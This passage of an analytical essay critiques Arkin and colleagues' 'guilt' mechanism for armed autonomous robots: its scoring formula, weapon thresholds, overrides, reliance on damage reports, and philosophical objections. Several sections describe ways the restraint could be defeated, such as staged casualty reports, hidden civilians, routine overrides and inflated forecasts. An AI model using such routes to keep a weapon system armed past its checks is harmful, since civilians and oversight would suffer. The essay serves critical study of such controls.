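| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
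| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what military necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

These contributions add up to 77. The mission was of medium importance, for which the scaling factor is 0.75, so Arkin and colleagues calculate the guilt from the strike as:

0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

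Neither θ nor τ appears in this sum, so both were presumably zero. With a θ of 10, the result would have been 50.25.

The second component counts every noncombatant casualty, including those the robot forecast. If the robot predicts three deaths and causes four, the component's value is four. The forecast affects only whether the adaptor adds any guilt and the values of the two "excess" components.

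Those excess components are harder to interpret. The robot had forecast no casualties and two people died, yet the value for excess noncombatant casualties is 1. Arkin and colleagues explain that low levels of unexpected damage count as an underestimate "of a single magnitude". The number therefore measures how badly the robot misjudged the strike, on a scale whose steps they do not define. But they define the component as a number of casualties. If the program had entered two casualties instead of one step, the sum would have been 0.75 × (2 + 100 + 25) = 95.25, and a single bomb would have brought the robot close to losing all its weapons.

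The definition and the example also use different benchmarks. The definition counts harm as excess when it goes beyond what the target's importance permits, whereas the example counts harm beyond the robot's forecast. The robot might forecast no deaths from an attack on a target important enough to justify three. If two people die, the harm exceeds the forecast but not the limit. Ignoring any damage to buildings, the definition gives 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points of guilt, while the method in the example gives 0.75 × (2 + 50) = 39. Arkin and colleagues connect the two benchmarks by pointing out that the target's importance affects which weapon the robot selects, and therefore its forecast, but the benchmarks can still differ.

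Because friendly casualties have infinite weight, a single one raises the robot's guilt to the maximum. The importance of the mission makes no difference, because halving an infinite value leaves it infinite.

When there are no friendly casualties, however, the formula multiplies zero by infinity, which has no defined value. In the standard arithmetic most computers use, the result is a value called "not a number". Any sum that includes this value is also not a number, and a test of whether it exceeds a threshold is always false. A program that followed the formula literally would therefore never switch off a weapon after an ordinary strike. The prototype did produce 57.75, so it must have handled this case separately. The simplest rule is to skip the term when there are no friendly casualties and set the guilt variable to its maximum when there are any.

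The scaling factor is 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The table applies the other factors to the first strike to show how much they change the result. Its last column assumes that the robot repeats the same mistake and that all its weapons are deactivated when its guilt reaches 100, the maximum in the scenario.

| Military necessity | Scaling factor | Guilt from the first strike | Identical strikes needed to reach 100 |
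|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 3 |

Arkin and colleagues intend this effect, and they describe the high setting as one in which significant collateral damage is acceptable without much guilt. But military necessity affects the calculation twice. A more important target permits more harm before any of it counts as excess, and a more important mission then reduces the guilt for any excess. The researchers do not recommend these values for any real mission.

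### How the robot loses its weapons

In its basic form, the restriction is a single switch:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

V_guilt is the guilt variable, Max_guilt is its maximum, and P_l-ethical is the set of lethal actions that the robot may ethically take. ∅ is the empty set, so no lethal action is permissible once V_guilt passes Max_guilt. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of class slides about Arkin's 2009 book, gives the same rule for restricting the robot during a mission and lists reflection after the mission as the other half of the adaptor. Once the rule has ruled out lethal actions, later changes in V_guilt do not make them permissible again.

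The prototype adds intermediate steps before the robot loses all its weapons. It sorts the weapons into classes of similar destructive power and gives each class its own guilt threshold, with the lowest threshold for the most destructive class. When the guilt variable exceeds a class's threshold, the adaptor disables that class for the rest of the mission. The designer or commander sets the maximum guilt value, at which all weapons are disabled.

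In the scenario, each of the robot's three weapons is its own class. Arkin and colleagues do not give the three thresholds in the 2012 paper, but the robot lost only its bombs after the first strike, so the threshold for bombs must be below 57.75 and those for the missiles and the gun must be at least that high. On a high-necessity mission, the same strike would have produced only 38.5 points, and the robot would have lost its bombs only if their threshold was below 38.5.

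In the second kill zone, the robot finds another target and has to use the missiles because its bombs are unavailable. The collateral damage again exceeds the forecast, with more noncombatant casualties. The guilt variable reaches 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon.

Arkin and colleagues do not give the sum for the second strike, which must have added at least 42.25 points. If the only unexpected harm was to noncombatants, and the robot underestimated it by one step, the strike must have caused at least seven casualties, because 0.75 × (50 + 7) is 42.75 and six casualties give only 42. An underestimate of two steps would have been enough with any number of casualties. In either case, the robot loses its missiles and gun at the same time, so the scenario shows only one intermediate step, the loss of the bombs.

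### Overrides and reviews

An operator can restore the weapons before the mission ends. The wider architecture already had a procedure for overriding the robot's ethical limits, and Arkin and colleagues based its conditions on the work of the just-war philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer describes four ways people may treat the laws of war: ignore them because breaking them seems to bring more benefit, let them erode because their cause feels urgent, respect them whatever the consequences, or set them aside only when facing an "imminent catastrophe". Arkin and colleagues want the robot to respect the laws whatever the consequences. Only a human may make the exception for a catastrophe, and the robot must warn that person about what the decision involves.

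Arkin (2010), in *What's Next Indeed!*, a set of lecture slides, writes the procedure as a logical formula. In words, the robot has permission to fire if one, and only one, of these statements is true:

- The operator has ordered an override.
- The attack violates no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it.

Logicians call this an "exclusive or". Without an override, the robot may fire when its rules allow and require the attack. An override reverses this, so the robot may carry out an attack its rules forbid but must hold back from one they would have approved. The override has to apply to one situation at a time, as it does in the formula, because if an operator left it on, the robot would be permitted to carry out every forbidden attack and none of the approved ones.

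The formula does not include the guilt variable. Arkin and colleagues write that an operator who lifts the adaptor's restriction must submit to an external review of that decision. The display in the simulated mission shows an operator starting such an override.

Walzer's standard of imminent catastrophe was meant for a different situation and does not obviously apply here. A robot that has lost its weapons through guilt may be facing a lawful target that the governor would have let it attack an hour earlier. An operator who rearms it is overruling a precaution, but may not be breaking any law of war. Arkin and colleagues do not propose another standard for when an operator would be justified.

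They also do not specify how much an override lowers the guilt variable, which nothing else can lower during a mission. If the variable returns to zero, the robot can make the same series of mistakes again before it loses all its weapons. If it stays at 100 while the weapons come back on, it is already above every threshold, and the program would need some other rule to respond to the next mistake.

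The alternative to an override is the after-action review, which could give the governor new prohibitions. Arkin's 2010 definition of the adaptor also includes passing the change on to all similar robots, which he calls group learning. Group learning would help correct an error in software the robots share, but it would also copy a badly written prohibition to all of them. Without the learning step, which the prototype lacked, a review could return the weapons to a robot whose forecasts were no better than before.

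### What the simulation tested

In the final report to the US Army, Arkin writes that this proof of concept demonstrated the usefulness of guilt "for altering behavior based on emotional state". The simulation supports this claim if "emotional state" means the value of the guilt variable. The software detected a discrepancy, calculated an amount of guilt, added it to the total and disabled the correct weapons, and the robot continued with its remaining weapons.

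Arkin wanted the adaptor to make guilt-inducing events rarer, but the published scenario does not measure how often they recur. The researchers also did not compare the outcome with the same mission flown without an adaptor. In the scenario as written, the adaptor works as designed and the robot loses its bombs, but the robot then causes more unexpected noncombatant casualties with a missile.

A real system would need values with some basis. Arkin and colleagues suggest finding them through simulation or reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its settings by trial and error to earn a higher score. They had not developed the learning method, and someone would first have to decide what should raise the score. Simulation is similarly limited, because its results would depend on how often and how badly the simulated forecasts were wrong.

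The researchers' main defence of the prototype is that the adaptor can only take weapons away, so whatever numbers it uses, a robot able to "throw down one's arms" after an unexpected result is better than one without any such mechanism. Unless an operator intervenes, the adaptor never leaves the robot with more weapons than it would otherwise have had. But the numbers determine when the restriction starts. With a high enough θ or a low enough scaling factor, the robot could repeat the same mistake for a whole mission and keep every weapon it started with.

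## Would the rule prevent civilian harm?

The adaptor does guarantee one thing, as long as nobody overrides it and the robot learns of the damage it does. Call a strike "bad" if it does more harm than the robot forecast, by more than the tolerance. If every bad strike adds g to the guilt variable, and the robot loses all its weapons at M, then the number of bad strikes one robot can make in a mission is at most

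⌈M/g⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. In the helicopter scenario M is 100 and g is 57.75, so M/g is about 1.7 and the limit is two.

The limit applies to each robot separately. Twenty robots that do not share guilt could make 40 bad strikes in total, all from the same software error. On a mission of high importance, where g falls to 38.5, the limit is three strikes each, or 60 in total. A single guilt variable for the whole group would reduce the total to two or three, plus any weapons already in the air, but then all twenty would lose the use of their bombs because of one robot's mistake.

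The limit also depends on the robot learning the result of one strike before it makes the next. If damage reports take an hour and the robot fires every 25 minutes, it will have made two more strikes before the first report arrives. The limit covers only one mission. Arkin and colleagues require a review only after the robot has lost all its weapons, and they do not say whether guilt carries over to the next mission. If it returns to zero, a robot that makes one bad strike on every mission will never trigger a compulsory review.

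The rule does not limit how much harm a single strike can do. If a first strike unexpectedly killed two hundred people, the guilt variable would exceed its maximum only after they had died.

### What the weights respond to

The wider architecture's stated goal is to make noncombatants safer, so one would expect guilt to rise with the harm they suffer. The table applies the scenario's weights to several outcomes. It uses the written definition of "excess" harm, which is harm beyond what the target's importance allows.

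| Outcome of one strike | Guilt, medium importance | Guilt, high importance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten civilian deaths, all forecast | 0 | 0 |
| Ten civilian deaths, more than forecast but within the allowed level | 7.5 | 5 |
| No deaths, one step of excess damage to a building | 18.75 | 12.5 |
| Two civilian deaths, one step of excess | 39 | 26 |
| Five civilian deaths, one step of excess | 41.25 | 27.5 |
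| One unexpected friendly casualty | Maximum | Maximum |

One step of excess structural damage therefore adds as much guilt as 25 civilian deaths within the allowed level. Once a strike counts as excessive, further deaths add little guilt until the misjudgment reaches the next step. Three more deaths, for example, add only 2.25 points at medium importance.

There is a reasonable case for making the adaptor respond to surprise more than to harm, if its job is to detect faults. The governor handles forecast harm, which leaves the adaptor to handle errors in the forecast. Ten correctly forecast deaths, however terrible, are evidence that the collateral damage estimator works, while an unexpectedly wrecked building is evidence that its blast predictions are wrong.

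There is no reason to make a fault detector less sensitive on an important mission, because the estimator is no more accurate there. The governor already accounts for the target's importance before the robot fires, so halving the guilt afterwards only lets the robot make more mistakes when the pressure to use force is greatest.

Commanders could also change how much harm counts as excessive. The US military has used a similar figure, the noncombatant casualty value. In PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the US Joint Staff, describes it as a kind of cap on the acceptable number of civilian casualties. He says that the military raised it in late 2016 and that it is logical to conclude more civilian casualties followed. If commanders raised the equivalent figure in Arkin's architecture,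 the governor would approve more harmful attacks and the adaptor would add less guilt for the same number of deaths.

A pessimistic estimator could have a similar effect. Suppose a target is important enough to justify five civilian deaths, and the estimator always forecasts five. The governor approves the attack, and if the strike kills four civilians, it adds no guilt because the toll is below the forecast. Anyone adjusting the software to keep robots armed for longer would have a motive to inflate its forecasts.

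The infinite weight on friendly casualties is the hardest part of the rule to reconcile with protecting civilians. At medium importance, a strike would have to kill 134 civilians within the allowed level to produce as much guilt as one friendly casualty. A friendly casualty may well show that the robot cannot tell whom it is shooting at, which would be a good reason to stop it at once. But an unexpected civilian death can show the same thing, and the robot keeps some of its weapons after one.

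### Does the robot learn of the harm?

The limit of two covers only the bad strikes that the robot finds out about, and evidence from real air campaigns suggests the robot would miss many. The Intercept (2020) describes an unpublished US Defense Department study of air strikes in Afghanistan. In 90% of the cases analysed, the initial damage assessment from the air missed civilian casualties that ground forces later identified. *In Search of Answers*, a Center for Civilians in Conflict report on how the US military investigates civilian harm, made the figure public.

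If a robot had the same one-in-ten chance of detecting each bad strike, it would make 20 bad strikes on average by the time it detected its second. Together, twenty such robots would make 400 on average. This is only an illustration, because nobody outside the military can check how the study chose its cases. Ground forces may have investigated mainly the strikes that already looked suspicious, or those where casualties were hard to see from above. The robot would also use reports from commanders on the ground, as it did in the scenario, so its performance would depend on how often friendly troops were nearby.

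Better cameras would not solve the whole problem. In March 2017, US-led forces bombed a building in Mosul, Iraq, that they had watched closely. Iraqi and US forces said they had not known that civilians were sheltering inside. According to The Intercept, people had to visit the site to find the bodies on the lowest floors and talk to relatives to identify them. A robot circling overhead would have seen only a collapsed building, so it might have added some guilt for structural damage but none for the people underneath.

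Other comparisons between official counts and outside counts point the same way:

- By the US-led coalition's own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq killed civilians, or about one in 157, as Democracy Now! (2017) reported. Journalists for *The New York Times Magazine* visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes and found civilian deaths in one in five, a rate about 31 times as high.
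- For the first two years of the campaign against the Islamic State, official estimates put the civilian death toll at 152. The monitoring group Airwars put civilian casualties at a minimum of 1,500, according to Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*.
- In a later investigation based on Pentagon documents, The New York Times found that the military had dismissed many allegations of civilian casualties after hardly examining them. Its reporters, who visited a sample of sites, found hundreds of deaths missing from the official count.

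Inaccurate damage assessment explains only part of these gaps. Some deaths went uncounted because no sensor could detect them, and others because officials did not investigate the reports they received. Arkin could fairly say that a robot has no reputation to protect and would not dismiss an allegation out of embarrassment. But the robot cannot interview relatives or dig through rubble, so it relies on people to do that and report what they find, and any allegation they dismiss never reaches the guilt variable.

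How well the adaptor would work also depends on the type of mistake. *Mistakes in War* (2024) sorts errors in the US counterterrorism campaign into five kinds: misidentified targets, undetected civilians, secondary explosions, civilians who entered the area after the weapon's release, and faulty estimates of proportionality. The adaptor should do best with secondary explosions, because they are visible from the air and can be recognised without knowing who the victims were. Airwars describes strikes on fuel trucks that set off large explosions and killed the civilian drivers, and a strike on a crowded Mosul neighbourhood in January 2017 that killed at least 15 civilians. The declassified military assessment of the Mosul strike attributes it to "unexpected collateral damage", which the adaptor is meant to register. The adaptor would do worst with misidentified targets, because it would count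 the dead as enemies.

Good reporting takes an organisation as well as sensors. Reliable counts of civilian casualties in Afghanistan existed only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, according to *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a division of the Joint Staff that studies lessons from past operations. To get these counts, the military had to create reporting procedures and a staff to run them. The paper also mentions "persistent challenges" in assessing civilian casualties after strikes.

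More recently the US military has lost some of this capacity. In 2022 it adopted a plan of 133 actions for reducing and responding to civilian harm, including a shared platform for data on incidents. By February 2025 the platform was on track to open that October. Then two senior officials proposed major changes to the plan. The defence secretary had announced no decision on them by April 2026, but the department had already stopped funding the platform and lost or reassigned many of the staff, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026). The inspector general warned that the department might not comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. An adaptor deployed now would depend on these staff both for reports of casualties and for the review of whether a disarmed robot may fight again.

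The rule would be safer if it treated every strike as bad until somebody had verified the result. The robot could then no longer keep its weapons merely because nobody had looked. But in places with no ground forces to verify the results, it would lose its weapons after a couple of strikes, however accurate they were, and commanders would probably not accept that.

### Is a smaller weapon safer?

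The adaptor takes away the most destructive weapons first, on the assumption that the robot will then do less unintended damage. But the bombs in the scenario are precision-guided, and when the target is away from bystanders, a guided bomb may harm them less than a burst from a chain gun. Arkin and colleagues call the bombs potentially more effective than the missiles that replace them.

The robot's own forecasts make the difficulty clearer. Let W be all the combinations of weapon, aiming pattern and release position that the governor searches before an attack, W′ the ones that remain after the adaptor has removed a weapon, and D(w) the damage the estimator forecasts for combination w. Then, for the same chance of destroying the target,

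min D(w) over W′ ≥ min D(w) over W

because a search through fewer options can never find a better one. If the forecasts are right, taking a weapon away leaves the forecast damage the same or makes it worse, unless no acceptable combination remains and the robot holds its fire.

So the restriction can help only by making the robot attack less often or by protecting civilians from an estimator that errs more with large weapons than with small ones. The second is plausible for a bomb, since an error in predicting how far a large blast reaches can affect more people. It is less plausible when the error has nothing to do with the weapon. For example, if the estimator does not know that a truck carries fuel, a small missile can set the truck on fire just as a bomb can.

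Experience in Iraq also suggests that the adaptor places too few restrictions on the least destructive weapons. According to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, most noncombatant casualties there during the insurgency came from "escalation of force" incidents at checkpoints and around convoys, where soldiers used force against people who seemed to be a threat. These incidents caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. A robot at a checkpoint would probably rely on a gun, the last weapon it would lose under Arkin's scheme.

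The same paper recommends munitions that concentrate their fragments in a smaller area, fuses that operators can deactivate if the guidance system fails, and more nonlethal equipment such as dazzling lasers. It also notes that some commanders' guidance in Afghanistan inadvertently removed nonlethal options. An adaptor could avoid that mistake by ranking weapons by their risk to bystanders in a given setting. But that requires a good estimate of the risk, and the adaptor restricts the robot only because such an estimate has just failed.

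### Could an enemy provoke the robot's guilt?

An enemy who understood the rule could use it to disarm the robot. Enemies already exploit restraint. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis describes how Iraqi forces used human shields, placed equipment in protected sites and misused symbols such as the Red Crescent during the 2003 invasion.

An enemy could use visible human shields against the governor, which would forecast their deaths and might block the attack. To exploit the adaptor, the enemy would have to hide civilians so that the robot discovered them only after firing. With the scenario's numbers, two such discoveries would disarm the robot for the rest of the mission. The rule could therefore give a ruthless enemy a new reason to hide civilians, who would have to be killed for the tactic to work.

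False reports would take less effort. The robot accepts criticism only from operators and other friendly personnel, so an enemy could not send it a complaint directly. But its damage assessment also draws on any available intelligence, which might include a staged photograph. Staging the death of a friendly soldier would be the most effective trick, because a single unexpected friendly death disarms the robot immediately.

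Human armies face the same problem when they hold back to protect civilians, and it is seldom a good reason to abandon that restraint. An operator who suspects a trick can also restore the robot's weapons. But the danger grows with the number of robots that one report can disarm. Sharing guilt across twenty robots would be the simplest way to lower the limit of 40 bad strikes, but it would also let an enemy disarm all twenty with the same two incidents.

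### What happens to the people the robot protects?

Arkin's point that a robot need not protect itself addresses the danger to a disarmed robot, but not the danger to a convoy it is escorting or a village it is guarding when its weapons switch off.

The best evidence in Arkin's favour comes from Afghanistan. After a strike at Bala Balouk in May 2009 caused an outcry, the NATO-led force changed its guidance and training, and the civilian casualties it caused fell over time. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found no apparent cost to the mission and no apparent increase in friendly casualties, which suggests that restraint need not endanger one's own side.

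Those soldiers were still armed, however, and although they learned to wait when they could, they could shoot if an attack became serious. A robot that has reached its maximum guilt is not allowed to fire at all, even if it can clearly identify an attacker who is killing the people beside it. The comparison fits a robot that has lost only the use of its bombs much better than one that has lost the use of all its weapons.

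Commanders could reduce the danger by never making a robot the only defence, so that others could take over if it lost the use of its weapons. This backup would offset some of the reduction in soldiers that makes armed robots attractive.

### Could overrides become routine?

If others cannot fill the gap, somebody will want to press the override. If each override resets the guilt variable to zero, the limit with r overrides in a mission becomes

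(r + 1) × ⌈M/g⌉

so with the scenario's numbers, three overrides would raise it from two bad strikes to eight.

The external review that follows an override should discourage careless overrides, provided the review happens and has consequences. The Center for Civilians in Conflict found significant inconsistencies in when and how the US military investigated civilian harm, including failures to investigate some incidents that called for it. Operators who had seen such reviews have no consequences would have less reason to hesitate before overriding.

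If the guilt thresholds are so low that robots often lose their weapons over minor damage, operators will get used to restoring the weapons and may do so even after a serious error. A higher threshold would make each interruption more likely to indicate serious harm, but would allow more harm before the first one.

### Guilt that comes after the harm

Kevin LaGrandeur, a scholar who writes on technology and culture, raises a more basic objection in *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* (2015). Guilt software, he points out, can act only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. By his account, Arkin answers that the machine could learn to avoid similar situations. LaGrandeur doubts this because few battlefield situations are identical, and he asks how many atrocities one robot would have to commit before it had enough examples to learn from.

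The doubt about learning applies to the full design but not to the prototype, which can take away a bomb without the robot having to recognise that a new situation resembles an old one. LaGrandeur also criticises treating guilt as a variable that is either true or false, but the prototype avoids that problem because it uses a graded score.

His point about timing stands, and its importance depends on how much of the harm comes after the robot's second mistake. Suppose that two bad strikes disarm the robot, that it learns of each one immediately, and that every strike has the same chance of going wrong. If X is the number of bad strikes a mission would have without the rule, the rule prevents only those after the second, and the average number prevented is the expected value of max(X − 2, 0). The table uses the two rates of civilian deaths in Iraq as rough values for the chance that a strike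 goes wrong. It leaves out any benefit from the robot losing its bombs after the first bad strike.

| Strikes per mission | Chance that a strike goes wrong | Average bad strikes without the rule | Share the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 5 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 20 | 1 in 5 | 4 | 52% |
| 20 | 1 in 157 | 0.13 | 0.2% |

The rule prevents a lot of harm only if a robot carries out many strikes and often gets them wrong. A robot with that record should probably not be deployed.

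The picture improves if mistakes are concentrated in a few faulty robots. Imagine that 5% of robots have a defect that makes 30% of their strikes go wrong, while the rest go wrong 1% of the time. If a robot's first strike is bad, the probability that the robot is defective rises from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 61%

and after two bad strikes in a row it is about 98%. In that case a mistake is a strong warning of more to come, and disarming the robot early makes good sense. If every robot has the same chance of error, one bad strike provides no such warning, and the rule saves lives only by reducing the number of attacks.

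Human armies have tried to correct themselves after harming civilians, with mixed results. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* quotes Lewis on Afghanistan between 2006 and 2009. After each incident, the US military investigated, changed its guidance and promised that nothing similar would happen again, but the incidents continued. The situation improved after 2009, once the military tracked casualties systematically and could look for causes common to many incidents. In Lewis's 2013 analysis, commanders' directives worked better when they addressed the factors that had contributed to casualties.

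A guilt total resembles the earlier, less successful approach. It records that something went wrong and how badly, but not why, so it cannot help anyone find a common cause. The after-action review could help find one if the robot also recorded the forecast and outcome of each strike, including those that went well.

Arkin and colleagues reply that a robot able to lay down its arms is better than one that cannot. This is mostly right about the individual robot, since fewer attacks usually mean fewer accidents, though a robot may do more damage with a less suitable weapon or leave people undefended once disarmed. The reply is weaker if the mechanism leads commanders to deploy robots they would otherwise have kept at home, because the right comparison would then be with no armed robot at all. Arkin and colleagues also compare the adaptor only with having no mechanism, when designers could choose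 a simpler one.

### A plain limit on errors

The simplest alternative is a counter. After a set number of strikes that do more harm than forecast, the robot stops and waits for a person to review what happened. The table shows how many identical strikes a counter with a limit of two and the guilt rule at medium importance would each allow before the robot loses all its weapons.

| What happens on each strike | Guilt rule | Limit of two errors |
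|---|---|---|
| Two civilian deaths and a damaged building, as in the scenario | 2 | 2 |
| One step of excess damage to a building, no deaths | 6 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties underestimated by three steps | 1 | 2 |
| An unexpected friendly casualty | 1 | 2 |
| Ten civilian deaths, exactly as forecast | No limit | No limit |

In the case Arkin and Ulam simulated, the guilt rule and the counter disarm the robot at the same point. The counter needs no weights, θ or scaling factor, so a commander can understand it at once and an investigator can check it from the mission log. It also doesn't change when someone labels the mission highly important. But it treats a broken wall and a destroyed apartment block alike.

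Graded guilt takes into account how serious each error is. A very bad strike can disarm the robot immediately, and smaller errors can add up. The score can combine people's criticism with the robot's own assessment, and separate thresholds let the robot keep some weapons in the meantime. A counter could do most of this with two extra instructions, one to stop at once if unexpected deaths exceed a certain number and another to give up the bombs after the first error. Designers would still have to choose those numbers, but they could state them in terms of deaths and strikes, and people could debate them without first learning how much harm a point of guilt represents.

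The counter's other advantage is that it leads to an earlier human review, which could happen before the robot returns. After the first unexpected death, an operator could examine the evidence and decide whether the robot should continue. A quick decision would also help the people the robot is protecting, since it could leave the robot armed when the error was harmless or the report was false.

An immediate review needs a working communications link. In UNODA, Arkin gives the loss of such links as one reason for making military robots more autonomous. Automatic disarmament is most justified when the link is lost, because no one can tell the robot to stop. But the robot would also lose contact with people on the ground who could find the dead. It would have to judge its strikes from the air, with the kind of assessment that missed civilian casualties in 90% of the Afghan cases.

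## Is it right to call this state guilt?

In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Arkin and colleagues explain that "guilt" refers to the value of a variable that can change what the robot does. They add that the word does not mean the robot is "experiencing any internal sense of guilt".

Their wording elsewhere in the paper is looser. They introduce the formula as a way to calculate the guilt that a robot "should experience", and describe a robot that gives up its weapons as "willing and able" to do so. The footnote also covers only guilt, and they give no similar warning when they claim that a law-abiding robot "does indeed exhibit compassion".

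Most press accounts were hedged too. Georgia Tech's *Giving Robots a Humane Touch* (2009), a summary of an interview with Arkin, describes the adaptor as "modeled on human feelings of guilt". Barker, in *Robotic Guilt*, quotes a New York Times report as saying that it "helps the robot emulate guilt". The magazine item that Wallach and Allen reproduced credits the robots with "something akin to emotions", while Georgia Tech's *Robots to Shape Wars of Future* mentions "capabilities—if not exactly feelings". Zyga (2012), in *How to make ethical robots*, put "feel" in quotation marks when writing that a robot would feel guilt. An Army Times story, *Robots to shape wars of the future* (2009), was blunter, attributing to Arkin the view that robots may have "even a sense of guilt".

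These writers used the noun "guilt" carefully but were less careful with their verbs. According to the magazine item, robots with a high guilt level "may refuse to fight altogether". A soldier who refuses to fight still has a working rifle, but the robot stops because a program has switched off its weapons at a guilt level that the designer or commander chose.

### The anthropomorphism objection

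To anthropomorphise something is to attribute human qualities to it that it lacks. Applied to the adaptor, the objection runs as follows:

1. A state is guilt only if it has certain features, such as an unpleasant feeling or a recognition of having done wrong.
2. The guilt variable lacks these features.
3. Calling the variable "guilt" gives people false expectations of the robot.
4. Designers should not give part of a weapon a name that creates false expectations.

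They should therefore call the variable something else.

The footnote does not defeat this argument, because the argument does not accuse Arkin and colleagues of believing that robots have feelings. A disclaimer can prevent false expectations only in people who read it, and operators who see the word "guilt" on a display or newspaper readers who see it in a headline usually have no footnote to read.

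English also uses "guilt" for both being at fault and feeling at fault. A burglar is guilty from the moment he breaks in, even if he is not sorry, while a bereaved son may feel guilty about a death he could not have prevented. Arkin named the variable after the feeling. The magazine's headline, "Guilty Robots", sounds more like a verdict, and the international law blog Opinio Juris brought it to an audience of lawyers in *“Guilty Robots” in NYT Magazine Ideas 2009 Issue* (2009). Whether a robot can be at fault is a separate question from whether the variable resembles the feeling.

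### What does guilt require?

The most obvious thing the robot lacks is the pain of guilt. The philosophers Herbert Morris and Randolph Clarke hold that guilt is at least partly an unpleasant sensation, as Zac Cogley notes in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. The robot's guilt variable can rise to its maximum without the robot feeling anything unpleasant.

Suppose a driver looks at her phone and hits a cyclist, but feels nothing because she is taking a medicine that flattens her emotions. She admits that she did wrong, pays for the cyclist's treatment, visits him in hospital and never uses her phone in the car again. Most people would hesitate to say that she feels guilty, yet she does nearly everything that makes guilt worth having. The unpleasant feeling may therefore be essential to guilt but not to its good effects.

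One reason to prefer a robot without the feeling of guilt is that its makers may avoid creating a being that can suffer. LaGrandeur points out that extreme guilt can be self-destructive in people, and asks whether a machine that truly felt guilt might suffer or commit "suicide". If the lack of feeling were the only difference between the guilt variable and guilt, Arkin and colleagues could reasonably call the variable an improvement.

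The driver who feels nothing still understands that she did something wrong, but the adaptor probably doesn't. Cogley follows another philosopher, David Shoemaker, in defining guilt as caring about having done wrong. The adaptor's self-assessment registers only that a strike did more harm than forecast. If a bus turns into the street after the bomb has left the aircraft, the deaths exceed the forecast and the guilt variable rises, although nobody could have foreseen the bus. A person in that position might feel terrible too, but the philosopher Bernard Williams used a different term, "agent-regret", for what a lorry driver feels after killing a child through no fault of his own. The adaptor can't distinguish guilt from agent-regret. It also misses wrongful strikes that do no more harm than forecast, unless somebody complains.

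Guilt usually includes blaming oneself. After a strike, the adaptor treats the damage as caused by the robot's own weapon, but it does not calculate who was at fault. Its formula gives the same result whether a bad forecast came from the robot's software, an intelligence officer's outdated map or an enemy who hid civilians in a cellar. Smits and De Boeck included responsibility and negative self-evaluation among the components of guilt they considered, but the adaptor has no variable for either.

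Concern for the victim is harder to judge. The program would run the same way if its inputs counted broken crates in a warehouse instead of casualties. Once the adaptor is installed, its numbers are about people, because they come from sensors and from reports about people. A defender could point to this as a difference, but a life insurer's database is also about people and their deaths, and it has no concern for them. Concern usually shows in what someone does for the victim, and the adaptor does nothing for anyone it has harmed.

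A wish to repair the damage is perhaps the least strict requirement. A driver who kills someone and flees may feel intense guilt for years without making any amends, and someone whose victim has died may have nothing left to repair. It is easier to defend a weaker requirement than to insist on all five features in every case. A state can still be guilt if it lacks one or two of them, but not if it lacks all five.

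The robot's outward restraint is not enough to justify calling its state guilt. An electrical fuse melts when the current is too high, which stops the current until somebody replaces the fuse. Like the adaptor, it responds to an excess by shutting something down, and a person has to restore it, but nobody thinks a blown fuse is sorry. The table compares the adaptor with the fuse and with two drivers who have each hurt a cyclist.

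| | Driver who feels guilty | Driver who feels nothing but makes amends | Ethical adaptor | Fuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant feeling | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grasp of a wrong | Yes | Yes | Only of harm beyond the forecast, or of a complaint | No |
| Self-blame | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Concern for the victim | Usually | She acts on the victim's needs | No, though it counts casualties | No |
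| Wish to repair | Usually | Yes | No | No |
| Measure of seriousness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restraint afterwards | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The adaptor is more like the penalty points on a driving licence than a fuse, because it measures how bad an event was and keeps a running total. Drivers in Britain get more points for more serious offences and normally lose their licence if they reach 12 within three years. Like the guilt variable, the points can lead to the loss of a dangerous privilege. But they are a record that the authorities keep about a driver, who may or may not feel guilty about the offences.

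### Cogley's machine guilt

Cogley offers a way to defend something like guilt in robots without claiming that they feel anything. His argument starts from engineering. Fixed rules are not enough for a machine that works among people, and even a supermarket's self-checkout needs an attendant for unusual cases. Such a machine has to learn from experience, and much of what people need to learn about new social situations comes to them as criticism and blame. Since robots will sometimes make mistakes, they need an internal state that prompts them to revise how they represent the world. Cogley calls this state machine guilt. It has three parts:

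- a way to represent having done the wrong action within some domain of activity
- a way to represent how serious the wrong was
- a mechanism by which these representations make the robot change its assessment of which actions are right or wrong

Pain is not on the list. Cogley expects future military robots to have none, and notes that even in people the sensory side of pain can be separated from its unpleasantness. Engineers could therefore build something that works like guilt without being unpleasant. He says he isn't interested in whether it would make sense to call the result "guilt".

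He mentions Arkin's software as a rudimentary system that uses moral emotions to respond flexibly to events on the battlefield. By his own definition, though, the software does not have machine guilt. The software represents an unexpectedly harmful outcome, which is at best a rough substitute for a wrong. It does measure seriousness, though the same harm counts for less on an important mission.

The revision is missing altogether. If an operator restored the robot's bombs after the first strike, the governor would approve the same attack in the same circumstances. Cogley's example of a learning machine is a chess program that adjusts its representation of ideas such as king safety after feedback. The adaptor is more like a program that loses its queen through a bad move and then plays the next game without a queen, having learned nothing about chess.

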